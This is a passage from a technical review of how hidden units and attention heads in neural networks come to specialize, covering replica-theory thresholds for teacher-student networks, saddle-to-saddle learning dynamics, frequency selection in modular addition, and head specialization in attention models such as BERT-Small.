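The powers of Δ in these two approximations explain why the two kinds of network specialize differently. For sigmoidal units, specialization raises the free energy through a quadratic term and lowers it through a cubic one, so a very small amount never lowers it overall, however much data there is, but a large amount can. For ReLU units both terms are quadratic, so with enough data even the slightest specialization lowers the free energy. The table shows the value of a = βP/(DK) at which a network with a given Δ has the same free energy as an unspecialized one.

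| Specialization Δ | Break-even a, sigmoidal units | Break-even a, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 378 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 7.1 |
| 0.76 | 69 | 8.8 |
| 0.95 | 92 | 14.5 |

As a increases, the most probable state of a sigmoidal student jumps at a = 69.1 from no specialization (Δ = 0) to Δ ≈ 0.76, about three quarters of full alignment. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. A ReLU student instead has a continuous transition, in which Δ rises smoothly from zero once a passes 2π ≈ 6.28. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl had already found this contrast for small β.

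With a first-order transition, a state can also be stable without being optimal. In wide sigmoidal networks, a specialized state first appears at a = 61.0, with a higher free energy than the unspecialized one. Beyond a = 69.1 it has the lower free energy, but the unspecialized state remains a local minimum until a reaches about 4πK. For a network with five units, these values are 44.3, 46.6 and 62.8. A student can therefore remain unspecialized well beyond the value of a at which specialization becomes optimal.

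Sigmoidal networks with only two units are an exception. Exchanging R and S then just relabels the teacher's two units, so the free energy cannot depend on the sign of Δ and has no cubic term. Biehl and colleagues found a continuous transition at a = 23.7 for two units and first-order transitions for three or more. They also sampled students with 50 inputs at β = 0.8. The student-teacher overlaps formed one cluster at low a and two at high a, as the theory predicts.

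Afanah and Rosenow extended the ReLU result to every temperature. Writing α = P/(DK) for the number of examples per weight, they found a critical value of

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

The critical number of examples per weight, α_c, is 6.85 at β = 1, 1.83 at β = 5 and 0.63 at β = 100. It approaches 0.57 as β grows without limit, so a ReLU student can begin to specialize with fewer examples than it has weights.

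Just above the threshold, Δ grows as the square root of α − α_c. At β = 5, their expansion gives Δ ≈ 0.65 × √(α − α_c), or about 0.065 when α is 0.01 above the threshold and 0.13 when it is 0.04 above. Specialization rises steeply but continuously at first. The error falls more gradually, in proportion to α − α_c, because it depends on Δ².

Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik did the corresponding calculation for sigmoidal units in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*. The transition stays first-order at all the temperatures they considered. As β goes to infinity, the student abruptly becomes a perfect copy of the teacher at α = 1, where the number of examples equals the number of weights. With abundant data, the two kinds of network behave alike again, and their errors fall as 1/(αβ).

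How a wide network specializes thus depends on its activation function, even when the permutation symmetry is the same. This result concerns students whose architecture matches the teacher's. When Goldt and colleagues trained five-unit students on two-unit teachers with slightly noisy labels, the sigmoidal student specialized clearly, but every unit of the ReLU student kept an appreciable overlap with the teacher's units. Reaching the threshold for a matched ReLU student therefore does not guarantee that a student with spare units will specialize clearly.

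### What the replica calculations assume

Outside the small-β limit, the theory has to take the logarithm of a sum over all students and average it over random training sets. The replica method avoids averaging the logarithm directly by considering n copies, or replicas, of the student that share one training set. It solves the problem for whole numbers n and then extends the answer to n = 0. This extension is a heuristic that no general theorem justifies.

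Ahr and colleagues and Afanah and Rosenow make three further assumptions:

- All pairs of copies have the same statistical relation to each other, a property called replica symmetry.
- Each student unit has one overlap with its own teacher unit and another, common overlap with all the rest.
- D and K are both infinitely large, but K is negligible compared with D.

Afanah and Rosenow did not test whether their solution stays stable if replica symmetry breaks. Their threshold at small β is better supported, because it agrees with a calculation that does not need replicas.

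The method also has some rigorous support. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) proves the replica formula for a related class of networks with a fixed number of hidden units, subject to one unproven technical assumption. The proof assumes that the student is given the statistical rules that produced the teacher and makes the best possible use of its data. It does not cover training at an arbitrary temperature.

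An exact equilibrium result may not describe gradient descent. Ahr and colleagues tested this by training students with ten hidden units and 150 inputs by stochastic gradient descent on 7,500 examples, or five per weight. At learning rates below about 2, the training and test errors on the plateaus where training lingered mostly matched the theory's specialized and unspecialized states. At higher rates, the test error could be well above the prediction. Ahr and colleagues could not translate the learning rate into a value of β, and they warn against expecting the sharp transition to occur at the same point under gradient descent.

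### Comparing thresholds

The published thresholds look inconsistent partly because papers measure the amount of data differently. In the table, a threshold is the point where the specialized state becomes best. Sign units output only +1 or −1, and the final output of the networks in Aubin and colleagues' work is also +1 or −1.

| Student | Measure of data | Threshold | Transition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
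| 2 sign units | P/D | 2.04 | continuous | Aubin and colleagues |
| Many sign units | P/(DK) | 7.65 | first-order | Aubin and colleagues |
| 2 sigmoidal units, β near 0 | βP/(DK) | 23.7 | continuous | Biehl and colleagues |
| Many sigmoidal units, β near 0 | βP/(DK) | 69.1 | first-order | Biehl and colleagues |
| Many sigmoidal units, β infinite | P/(DK) | 1 | first-order | Ahr and colleagues |
| Many ReLU units, β near 0 | βP/(DK) | 6.28 | continuous | Afanah and Rosenow |
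| Many ReLU units, β infinite | P/(DK) | 0.57 | continuous | Afanah and Rosenow |

The value 2.04 for two sign units counts examples per input, so it corresponds to 1.02 examples per weight. The value 69.1 is the number of examples per weight multiplied by β, so at β = 0.01 it corresponds to 6,910 examples per weight. Sign units need more examples than sigmoidal units at infinite β, partly because their labels are only yes or no, while the labels for sigmoidal units are exact real numbers.

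### Enough data in principle, too little in practice

In networks with many sign units, Aubin and colleagues found a large gap between what the data allow and what a known efficient algorithm achieves. A specialized solution first exists at 7.17 examples per weight. At 7.65 it becomes the best solution, and the lowest achievable error rate drops abruptly from a plateau of about 28%. To see whether an efficient method could reach this solution, they analysed approximate message passing, which repeatedly refines its estimates of the weights.

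Approximate message passing stayed in the unspecialized state well beyond the threshold of 7.65DK examples, where D is the number of inputs and K is the number of hidden units. That many examples are enough in principle to determine a specialized solution, but according to the analysis, the algorithm cannot reach the best solution until the number is of order DK². With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, the threshold is about 765,000 examples, while the algorithm needs on the order of 10 million. Researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm can do better on this kind of problem.

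The same power of K appears for sigmoidal networks. The unspecialized local minimum found by Biehl and colleagues disappears at βP/(DK) = 4πK, so the number of examples P is again proportional to DK². In Saad and Solla's equations for one-pass training, the plateau lasts about (πK/η) · ln D for wide networks, and the learning rate η must stay below roughly 5.4/K for the student to settle into the correct solution. The number of examples needed to leave the plateau therefore grows at least as fast as DK² ln D. In all three cases, the obstacle is an unspecialized state that remains attractive, or that training leaves slowly, after a better state has become available.

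### When the network is as wide as its input

All of these results assume that K is much smaller than D. In the wide networks of Zhou and colleagues, where K is proportional to D, the escape no longer follows a logarithm. Once the student as a whole has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, only higher-order parts can pull a student unit towards a particular teacher unit, and their pull is very weak when the overlap ω is small:

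dω/dt ∝ ω^(p−1).

Here p is the lowest degree above two that appears in the activation function's Hermite polynomial expansion, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Solving this equation gives a waiting time proportional to 1/ω₀^(p−2), where ω₀ is the starting overlap. Halving ω₀ therefore doubles the wait for tanh and quadruples it for ReLU, whereas under exponential growth, halving ω₀ would only add a fixed amount of time.

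Each student unit starts with some overlap with each of the K teacher units, and the largest of these overlaps is of order √(ln K/K), somewhat bigger than a typical one. At a fixed learning rate, the number of examples needed before specialization then grows as K^(1+p/2), apart from logarithmic factors. If the learning rate has to shrink with width to control the noise, the number grows as K^p/(ln K)^(p−2). This is nearly K⁴ for ReLU and nearly K³ for tanh, which matches the DK² of narrower networks when D is proportional to K.

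In simulations with up to 560 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.1, the onset of specialization followed the fixed-rate formula. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the parts of the function the student has already learned constrain its weights, which suppresses much of the noise. A measurement of how far the overlaps drifted during the plateau supported this explanation.

ReLU units thus lose their advantage in very wide networks. When K is much smaller than D, even slight specialization improves the fit because of the quadratic part of the ReLU function. When K is comparable to D, the student can fit that part without matching any individual teacher unit, so specialization depends on the fourth-order part. That part is the same for a teacher's weight vector and its negative, so some ReLU units align with the wrong sign. With outgoing weights fixed, the student can then get stuck with units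 that have specialized but do not reproduce the teacher. Tanh units don't have this problem because their third-order part depends on the sign.

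## Why do some units learn first and take the strongest features?

Saad and Solla's plateau ends with a single escape, in which all the student units specialize together. When every weight starts close to zero, the loss often falls in several steps instead, and at each step a few units learn a feature while the weights of the rest stay tiny. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics because the network lingers near one saddle after another.

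Some units learn first because they start out larger or better aligned with the remaining error. A unit's growth rate depends on its size and on how well its output correlates with that error, so these units grow faster, which makes them larger still. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a theory that predicts when each drop in the loss happens and how large it is.

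### Dormant and active units

The theory covers two-layer networks trained by gradient flow on squared error, with an activation function that outputs zero for an input of zero. Let θ be the vector of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and let s be its length. A unit is dormant while s is close to zero, because it then adds almost nothing to the network's output. It is active once s is of ordinary size. The gradient is zero when the active units have fitted the target as well as they can on their own and all the other units are at zero. Training can therefore stall at many points, each with its own set of active units.

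The residual r(x) is the difference between the target and the network's output. Dormant units barely change it, so they do not affect one another, and each responds only to its own utility:

U(θ) = average of (the unit's output × r(x)).

Utility is high when the unit's output correlates strongly with the remaining error. It also depends on the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a small tanh or ReLU unit doubles both its activity and its outgoing weight, which quadruples its utility. For a unit that squares its input, utility rises eightfold. Let κ be the power in this relationship, so κ = 2 for the tanh or ReLU unit (quadratic utility) and κ = 3 for the squaring unit (cubic utility). If θ̄ is the unit's direction, meaning θ rescaled to length 1, then

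ds/dt = ηκ · s^(κ−1) · U(θ̄)

dθ̄/dt = η · s^(κ−2) · (the part of the gradient of U at right angles to θ̄).

The first equation describes the rich-get-richer effect, and the second describes how the unit turns towards directions with higher utility. The second has one fewer factor of s, so at s = 0.01 turning is about 100 times faster than growth. A unit does most of its turning while it is still too small to affect the output.

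Alternating Gradient Flows approximates training by repeating four steps:

1. Each dormant unit turns towards higher utility and slowly grows, while the loss stays flat.
2. The first dormant unit to reach length 1 becomes active.
3. All the active units adjust together until they can lower the loss no further. The loss drops, and an active unit occasionally becomes dormant again.
4. The new residual replaces the old one in the utility of every unit that is still dormant.

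Integrating the growth equation from the starting length s₀ up to 1 gives the jump time, at which a unit becomes active. It is the time t at which

ηκ × (utility added up from 0 to t) = c,

where c = ln(1/s₀) for κ = 2 and c = (s₀^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) for larger κ.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two units have the same constant utility and start with lengths 0.010 and 0.012. The table measures time so that ηκU = 1.

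| | Quadratic utility (κ = 2) | Cubic utility (κ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger unit activates at | 4.42 | 82.3 |
| Smaller unit would activate at | 4.61 | 99.0 |
| Larger unit's lead | 4% | 17% |
| Length of the smaller unit when the larger one activates | 0.83 | 0.057 |

With quadratic utility, both units grow by the same percentage in any given time, so the larger one stays 1.2 times as long as the smaller one. With cubic utility, a unit's percentage growth rate is proportional to its length, so the ratio between the two lengths keeps increasing. When the larger unit activates, it is almost 18 times as long as the smaller one.

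This affects whether the two units end up with the same role. In the quadratic case, the smaller unit is almost active when the loss drops, so the two are likely to share the feature. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes this as a known effect in shallow networks, where groups of units emerge with the same activity up to scaling. In the cubic case, the smaller unit is still tiny when the larger one takes the feature, and it can turn towards something else.

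A unit that starts longer can also activate first despite having lower utility. In the example, the smaller unit would activate first only if its utility were more than about 4% higher in the quadratic case (κ = 2), or about 20% higher in the cubic case (κ = 3). If both units started 100 times smaller, the required advantage would be about 2% in the quadratic case and still about 20% in the cubic case. So as the initial weights shrink, utility alone comes to determine the order when κ = 2, but starting length still matters when κ = 3.

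The same is true of the starting direction. With quadratic utility, a unit's turning time does not depend on its length, so as s₀ shrinks it becomes negligible compared with the wait, which grows as ln(1/s₀). With cubic utility, the turning time and the wait both grow in proportion to 1/s₀, so bad alignment delays a unit by a fixed fraction of the whole wait.

### How learning one feature delays the next

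A diagonal linear network, where unit i receives only input xᵢ and multiplies it by the product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, shows how the residual links the units. Suppose the target is 3x₁ + x₂, both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Unit i's maximum utility is half the absolute covariance between xᵢ and the residual. At the start, the covariances are 3.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂.

If both units start with length 0.01, η = 1 and turning takes no time, unit 1 activates at time 1.32. Its best output alone is 3.5x₁, which lowers the loss from 6.5 to 0.375. Because the inputs are correlated, this output also accounts for much of what x₂ could have explained, and the covariance of x₂ with the residual falls to 0.75. Unit 2 would have activated at 1.84 if the residual had not changed, but it activates at 3.07. The two units then settle at 3x₁ and x₂, and the loss reaches zero.

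For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that their method becomes exact as the initial weights approach zero. In that limit, it gives the same saddles and jump times as an earlier algorithm that Pesme and Flammarion derived from gradient flow. However, each unit in these networks is tied to its own input, so the units are not interchangeable. The theorem therefore gives the order in which features appear, but not which of several interchangeable units would learn a feature.

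In fully connected linear networks, the hidden units can be mixed in any invertible way without changing the function, so a feature need not belong to any particular unit. The features are singular modes, pairs of input and output directions ranked by a strength called the singular value. Kunin and colleagues conjecture a formula for the sequence in which modes are learned, and it fits their simulations well. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) contains a theorem that each mode activates at a time inversely proportional to its singular value, so the strongest modes activate first. If the initial weights have size ρ, training stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time of order one.

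### Modular addition: the strongest frequency comes first

Modular addition is a better test because the networks trained on it have interchangeable, nonlinear units. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by p. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Networks usually solve the task with hidden units that each respond to a number through a cosine, which completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and p. This number of cycles is the unit's frequency.

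Kunin and colleagues represented each number a by a fixed list of p values, shifted a places around a circle. A Fourier transform splits this list into waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Their units square their input, which makes utility cubic. They proved that the highest utility available from a frequency is proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so the theory predicts that frequencies appear in order of coefficient size, largest first.

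A simulation tested this with 18 units, p = 20, and a list of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The highest available utilities are in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1. According to the theory, each learned frequency lowers the loss by its squared coefficient divided by p, which gives plateaus at about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical run of the theory from the same initial weights closely followed gradient descent.

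The match is less exact for individual units. The proof for the drop in loss assumes that a group of units activates at once, and shows that six or more units can fit one frequency perfectly. In the simulation, the 18 units did form groups by frequency, and units within each group had different phases (horizontal shifts of the cosine).

The utility also appears to have local maxima at weaker frequencies, although Kunin and colleagues state that its only local maxima are at the strongest one. Their claim would mean that nearly every dormant unit turns towards the strongest frequency first. But when a unit of length 1 is tuned to a weaker frequency, replacing a small part ε of its weights with the strongest frequency reduces the utility from the weaker one in proportion to ε², and adds utility from the strongest one only in proportion to ε³. For small ε the loss is larger than the gain, so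 the unit turns back to the weaker frequency.

The growth equation suggests which frequency a unit will learn. If a frequency has coefficient C and makes up a part of size m of the unit's initial weights, that part grows at a rate proportional to C³m². The unit therefore learns the frequency with the largest initial C³m, provided that the phases are equally well aligned. With coefficients of 10 and 5, a unit learns the weaker frequency only if that frequency starts more than eight times as large. Most units will therefore learn the strongest frequency, which is enough to preserve the order in which features appear, but a few may learn a weaker one from the beginning.

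*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the ordering result to sequences of operations from any finite group, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Two-layer networks again learn the task's components one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

### When every frequency is equally strong

Most studies of modular addition use one-hot inputs, in which each number is a list of zeros with a single 1. All the nonzero frequencies then have the same coefficient, so the data give no frequency an advantage. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show from the statistics of the training data that it still makes sense to treat frequencies as the competitors, because each one grows almost independently of the others early in training.

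He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out what happens inside a single unit. Random initial weights contain every frequency. For each one, let A be its size in the incoming weights, B its size in the outgoing weights, and D the phase mismatch between the two layers, which is zero when the outgoing phase is twice the incoming phase. While all weights are small, squaring units follow

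dA/dt ≈ 2p · A · B · cos D

dB/dt ≈ p · A² · cos D,

and D moves towards zero. A frequency with a mismatch of 60° at first grows half as fast as a perfectly aligned one of the same size, and one with a mismatch above 90° shrinks before it grows. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the initial size and mismatch of each frequency determine which one comes to dominate the unit. They prove it for frequencies that start at the same size, where the smallest mismatch wins.

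The earlier table also shows why the winning frequency takes over a unit almost completely. Two frequencies in the same unit that start at sizes 0.010 and 0.012 with no mismatch behave like the two units with cubic utility, and the larger one becomes much larger than the other. With only exponential growth, they would keep their ratio of 1.2, and the unit would remain a mixture of the two.

In their follow-up paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that each unit almost surely ends up with a single component of the task. For modular addition and other operations where order does not matter, a given unit is equally likely to end up with any component. The proof assumes squaring units, training on all possible pairs, and gradient flow on directions drawn uniformly at random.

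This makes it possible to predict roughly how many units will learn each frequency, but not which units they will be. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies. If 512 units choose independently, each frequency should get about 47 units, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and the chance that any frequency is missing is negligible. With only 20 units, an average of 1.6 frequencies would be missing, and the missing ones would vary from seed to seed. In He and colleagues' experiment with 512 ReLU units, all 11 frequencies were present. Independence is a reasonable assumption only while the units are small, because later they all respond to the same shrinking residual.

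### Which frequencies survive in different seeds

Many networks keep only a few of the available frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all of them, about n/2 for modulus n. With another hidden layer or a trainable embedding (a learned list of values for each number), the count grew only in proportion to the logarithm of n, probably because all the units then read from the same embedding and can no longer learn their frequencies independently.

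A small random selection of frequencies is enough to solve the task. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on how many a network needs. For a modulus of n = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% probability that the correct answer beats every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, eight are enough. Many different selections therefore work about equally well, so the choice depends largely on the random seed. For composite moduli such as 66, however, frequencies that share a factor with the modulus can turn up at different rates from the others.

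*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the initial weights predict which frequencies a network keeps. The networks had a trainable embedding and two hidden layers of 100 units, and typically kept three to five frequencies. For each of ten initial embeddings, the researchers repeated training 50 times with different initial weights in the other layers and different training data. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength in the embedding and its survival rate was 0.85. The same initial embedding did not always lead to the same surviving frequencies, so the other random choices also mattered.

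An intervention gives stronger evidence that initial strength matters. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. They also tried setting two frequencies high and all the others close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the others instead of keeping the second. That may be because two frequencies are not enough. When the researchers removed all but a few frequencies from a trained network, it needed three to bring the loss near zero.

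Ding and colleagues also used each frequency's strength and growth in the first few steps to predict whether it would survive, with 83.8% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested frequencies survived. For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, predicting that none will is right 83% to 90% of the time.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) also finds that the selection depends on the seed, in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The five strongest frequencies in the embedding differed across the six seeds compared. Two sets of five drawn at random from the 56 possible frequencies would share fewer than one on average.

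### Deeper networks

The order of features is harder to predict in networks with more than two layers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed the first escape for smooth activations such as tanh, when the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Apart from constant factors, the escape time is

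- 1/Γ for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- 1/(Γε^(r−2)) for r = 3 or more.

Γ measures the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. With ε = 0.01 and Γ = 1, the formulas give an escape time of about 4.6 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. The number of small layers plays the same role as κ in the two-layer theory, and adding layers of ordinary size changes only the constant factor. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese set this constant from one initialization scale, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales.

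They also found that features sometimes appear together. When a network with a single output learns from a teacher with several features, its overlaps with all of them grow together during the first escape, in proportions set by the teacher and the inputs. This resembles the symmetric state on Saad and Solla's plateau. The result holds only when Γ is above zero, so it does not cover modular addition, where the answer is uncorrelated with either number on its own.

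Bantzis and colleagues prove that when the weights of a deep ReLU network leave the origin in the fastest possible direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. The incoming weights of all the units in such a layer are nearly multiples of one another, so the units differ in strength and sign but respond to nearly the same thing. They have not yet specialized. The effect strengthens slowly with depth. Apart from a constant, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times each of the others, or 2 times in layer 16. Earlier layers can be more varied, and in one example from the paper the first layer has rank two. Gradient descent might also leave the origin in a slower direction, which the theorem does not cover.

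What happens after the first escape is still mostly conjecture. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) prove for a broad class of deep networks that small weights near certain later saddles stay small for a long time while they settle into a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle, where a new subset of units had become active. They could not prove that this move happens, but they used the idea to design a training method that starts with one unit per layer and adds others step by step.

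### Are ordinary initial weights small enough?

This explanation assumes tiny initial weights, but most networks do not start with them. With the usual variance of 2/n, a ReLU unit's n incoming weights alone have a length of about 1.4, already above the length of 1 at which Alternating Gradient Flows counts a unit as active. With large enough initial weights, networks enter the kernel regime, where each weight moves very little and units hardly change what they respond to. A mean-field regime lies between the two extremes. Units learn features in this regime, but the dynamics are much harder to describe.

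Experiments on modular addition answer part of the objection. He and colleagues initialized 512 ReLU units with the default method of PyTorch, a software library, and then normalized the values. Each unit still ended up with a single frequency. The final specialization therefore does not depend on the vanishingly small initial weights that the theory assumes. However, He and colleagues used small initial weights to demonstrate the contest between frequencies, so the runs with default initialization do not show that the same early advantages decide which frequency wins.

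The analysis of deep networks weakens the objection further, since only some of the layers need small initial weights, though at least two must have them for the delay to grow with smaller initial weights. Rawal and DeWeese also point to earlier experiments in which image models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, had stepwise loss curves. Those experiments varied the scale of the initial weights or of feature learning, so they show that large models can learn in steps, but not that they normally do.

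Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves are often smooth and that their theory may apply only in certain regimes. They suggest that a smooth curve could still be the sum of many small steps. The loss alone cannot confirm this, because steady progress would produce the same curve. A better test would track the sizes and directions of individual units and check whether those that grow first are the ones the theory predicts from the initial weights.

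A network with larger initial weights may also reach similar dynamics. Bantzis and colleagues list several other ways to leave the kernel regime, including large learning rates, noisy training and weight decay. In Ding and colleagues' networks, which were trained with strong weight decay, all the frequencies shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to survive.

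## How do attention heads come to do different jobs?

Attention heads are as interchangeable as hidden units, but they process their input differently. A hidden unit outputs a single number, while a head scores every token in a sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens. Because the weights add up to 1, a standard head outputs something even when no token matches what it responds to, and this affects how a task is divided among heads.

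### A task with one token to find

Sagitova and colleagues study a task that a single attention layer can learn. Each sequence has L tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model must output that token. The signal is a weighted sum of F fixed directions, the features:

signal = θ₁k*₁ + θ₂k*₂ + … + θ_F k*_F.

The features are the same in every sequence, but the weights θ can vary. The flipping version has two features, one with a constant weight and one whose weight has a fixed size but a random sign. In the Gaussian version, each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν, which sets the strength of the feature.

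Each head h has one trainable vector, kₕ, and gives each token x the score kₕ·x. The softmax function makes the token's weight proportional to e raised to that score. The model averages the outputs of its H heads. The overlap mₕ𝒻 = kₕ·k*𝒻 measures how well head h aligns with feature f.

When D is large, the loss depends only on each token's weight averaged over the heads. If p is the average weight on the correct token, the loss is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the squared average weights on the other tokens. With five tokens and equal scores, every weight is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8. A model that always puts all its weight on the correct token has a loss of zero.

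### Heads first move together, then apart

In the flipping version, a positive overlap with the constant feature raises the correct token's score in every sequence. The gradient therefore pushes all the heads in the same direction, and it is strong from the start. The length of this stage, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, does not grow with D. It was about 1 in a simulation with two heads, ten tokens and D = 10,000.

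The flipping feature takes longer because a positive overlap with it raises the correct token's score in half of the sequences and lowers it in the other half. These effects cancel in the gradient, so the heads stay near a saddle until one develops a positive overlap and the other a negative one. The time they spend there grows with log D, as it does for hidden units. In the simulation, the heads began to separate at a time of about 10.

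The heads need more than order D sequences to find the constant feature and more than order D log D to begin specializing. Sagitova and colleagues prove the specialization result for small initial weights and a weak constant signal, and their simulations show the same two stages outside that range. In the Gaussian version, the average signal is zero, so the heads don't move together first, and the overlaps stay near zero until the heads separate.

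A small example shows why it helps for heads to separate. Suppose there are five tokens, and the signal changes a head's score for the correct token by +1 or −1, depending on the signal's sign. The head's weight on that token becomes 0.405 or 0.084, which averages 0.244, better than the original 0.2. If two heads have the same overlap, both have the higher weight in some sequences and the lower weight in others, and the average loss is 0.75. If their overlaps have opposite signs, one head has the higher weight whenever the other has the lower, so the model's weight is 0.244 in every sequence and the loss is 0.71. The example leaves out the random part of the scores. Including it would make identical heads even worse, because their errors do not cancel.

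### Why the strongest feature comes first

Sagitova and colleagues determine the order of learning from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the saddle. For softmax heads with small overlaps, a feature of variance ν changes the loss by about

A · (m₁ + … + m_H)² − Bν · (m₁² + … + m_H²), where B = (L − 1)(L − 2)/(HL³).

Here m₁ to m_H are the heads' overlaps with that feature, and A is positive. The first term raises the loss when heads move together and vanishes when their overlaps sum to zero. The second term lowers the loss as the overlaps grow. The loss therefore falls fastest when the heads split, and their overlaps then grow at rate 2Bν.

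Suppose two features have variances of 8 and 2, and all overlaps start at 0.01. By the time the overlaps with the stronger feature reach 1, those with the weaker one have reached only about 0.03. So the heads split along the stronger feature first, though they would split along features of equal strength at the same time. The formula also implies that doubling the number of heads halves the growth rate, because each head then contributes half as much to the output.

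Once the heads have split along one feature, the curvature changes. Their overlaps with the next feature tend to grow in a pattern that is at right angles to the existing one. For four heads, the result can look like this:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the stronger feature | + | + | − | − |
| Overlap with the weaker feature | + | − | + | − |

After the first split there are two kinds of head, and after the second there are four. With F features, softmax heads learn up to 2^F combinations of signs, so no head specializes in a single feature. In a simulation with three features, eight heads learned all eight combinations. The Hessian calculation supports only the beginning of this sequence. For the later steps, Sagitova and colleagues rely on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions of the equations for the overlaps.

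The initial weights influence which combination each head ends up with, but an early assignment can change. If too many heads start on one side of a feature, some can later switch sides until the split is even.

### Mixtures and redundant heads

The mixtures depend on the softmax function as well as the data. Sagitova and colleagues compare softmax with Bayes-softmax, which normalizes the scores of all heads and tokens together, so a head with low scores contributes almost nothing. With Bayes-softmax, each head tends to align with one feature, in either its positive or negative direction.

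The same contrast appeared in a more realistic test, where ten heads had to find a handwritten digit among five image patches. Each softmax head learned a blend of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct digit patterns. The way an attention layer normalizes its scores can therefore affect whether a head corresponds to a recognizable feature, even on the same task.

Ordinary softmax also prevents the model from solving the task perfectly. Suppose two heads have strong overlaps of opposite sign with the same feature. In each sequence, one head puts nearly all its weight on the correct token, while the other puts nearly all its weight on the wrong ones. The average weight on the correct token is then about 0.5, however strong the signal is. With five tokens, the loss cannot fall below about 0.31. Learning a fixed output weight for each head does not solve this, because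 either head can be the one that adds noise, depending on the sequence.

A variant called softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, which lets a head's weights sum to less than 1. Sagitova and colleagues prove that its error can approach zero as the signal becomes very strong. Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error if the signal has a limited number of values and there is a head for each of them.

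Models can also have more heads than they need. In an experiment with eight heads and four features, Sagitova and colleagues removed heads one at a time and rescaled the output. They could remove about four without losing much accuracy, which left roughly one head per feature. Removing more heads reduced accuracy more in models with softmax-1 or Bayes-softmax than in models with ordinary softmax, which suggests that the softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax heads were more specialized.

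### How predictable is the moment of specialization?

As with hidden units, the escape time of heads should become more predictable in relative terms as D grows. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the specialization time divided by ln(√D/η) converges to a fixed value as D goes to infinity, where η is the typical length of a head's initial vector. Lowering η also makes this ratio more predictable. With D = 10,000, lowering η from 1 to 0.001 raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 11.5, so the same random delay changes the ratio only 40% as much.

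For each setting, Sagitova and colleagues simulated 100 runs with two heads. As η fell, the average rescaled times for different values of D approached the same number, and the variance decreased. At a fixed D, some variance remained even for very small η, because the growth rate depends on the particular data. In the handwritten digit task, where the data were fixed, the rescaled time for each digit converged to a value specific to that digit, regardless of the initial weights.

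### Syntactic heads need enough data

In one-pass training, a change could be due to longer training or more data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by training BERT-Small on datasets of fixed size. BERT-Small is a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens, and it has four layers of eight heads each.

The datasets contained between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia. For each size, Catteau and colleagues trained five models with different seeds for 10,000 steps, using 256 sequences per step. Each model trained on every sequence about 2,560 times in the smallest dataset and 43 times in the largest. They evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate validation text.

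The attachment score measures specialization by testing whether heads attend according to grammar. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked". For each word in 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences, the word most strongly linked to it by a head's attention counts as that head's guess. The score is the share of correct guesses by the best single head in the model.

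The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the loss curves changed abruptly in the same range. Results also varied more between seeds there than elsewhere. Early stopping could have contributed to this result, because models trained on little data overfit early and their best checkpoints come from early in training. However, in the complete training curves, the sudden drop in loss that accompanies syntactic heads appeared only when the dataset was large enough.

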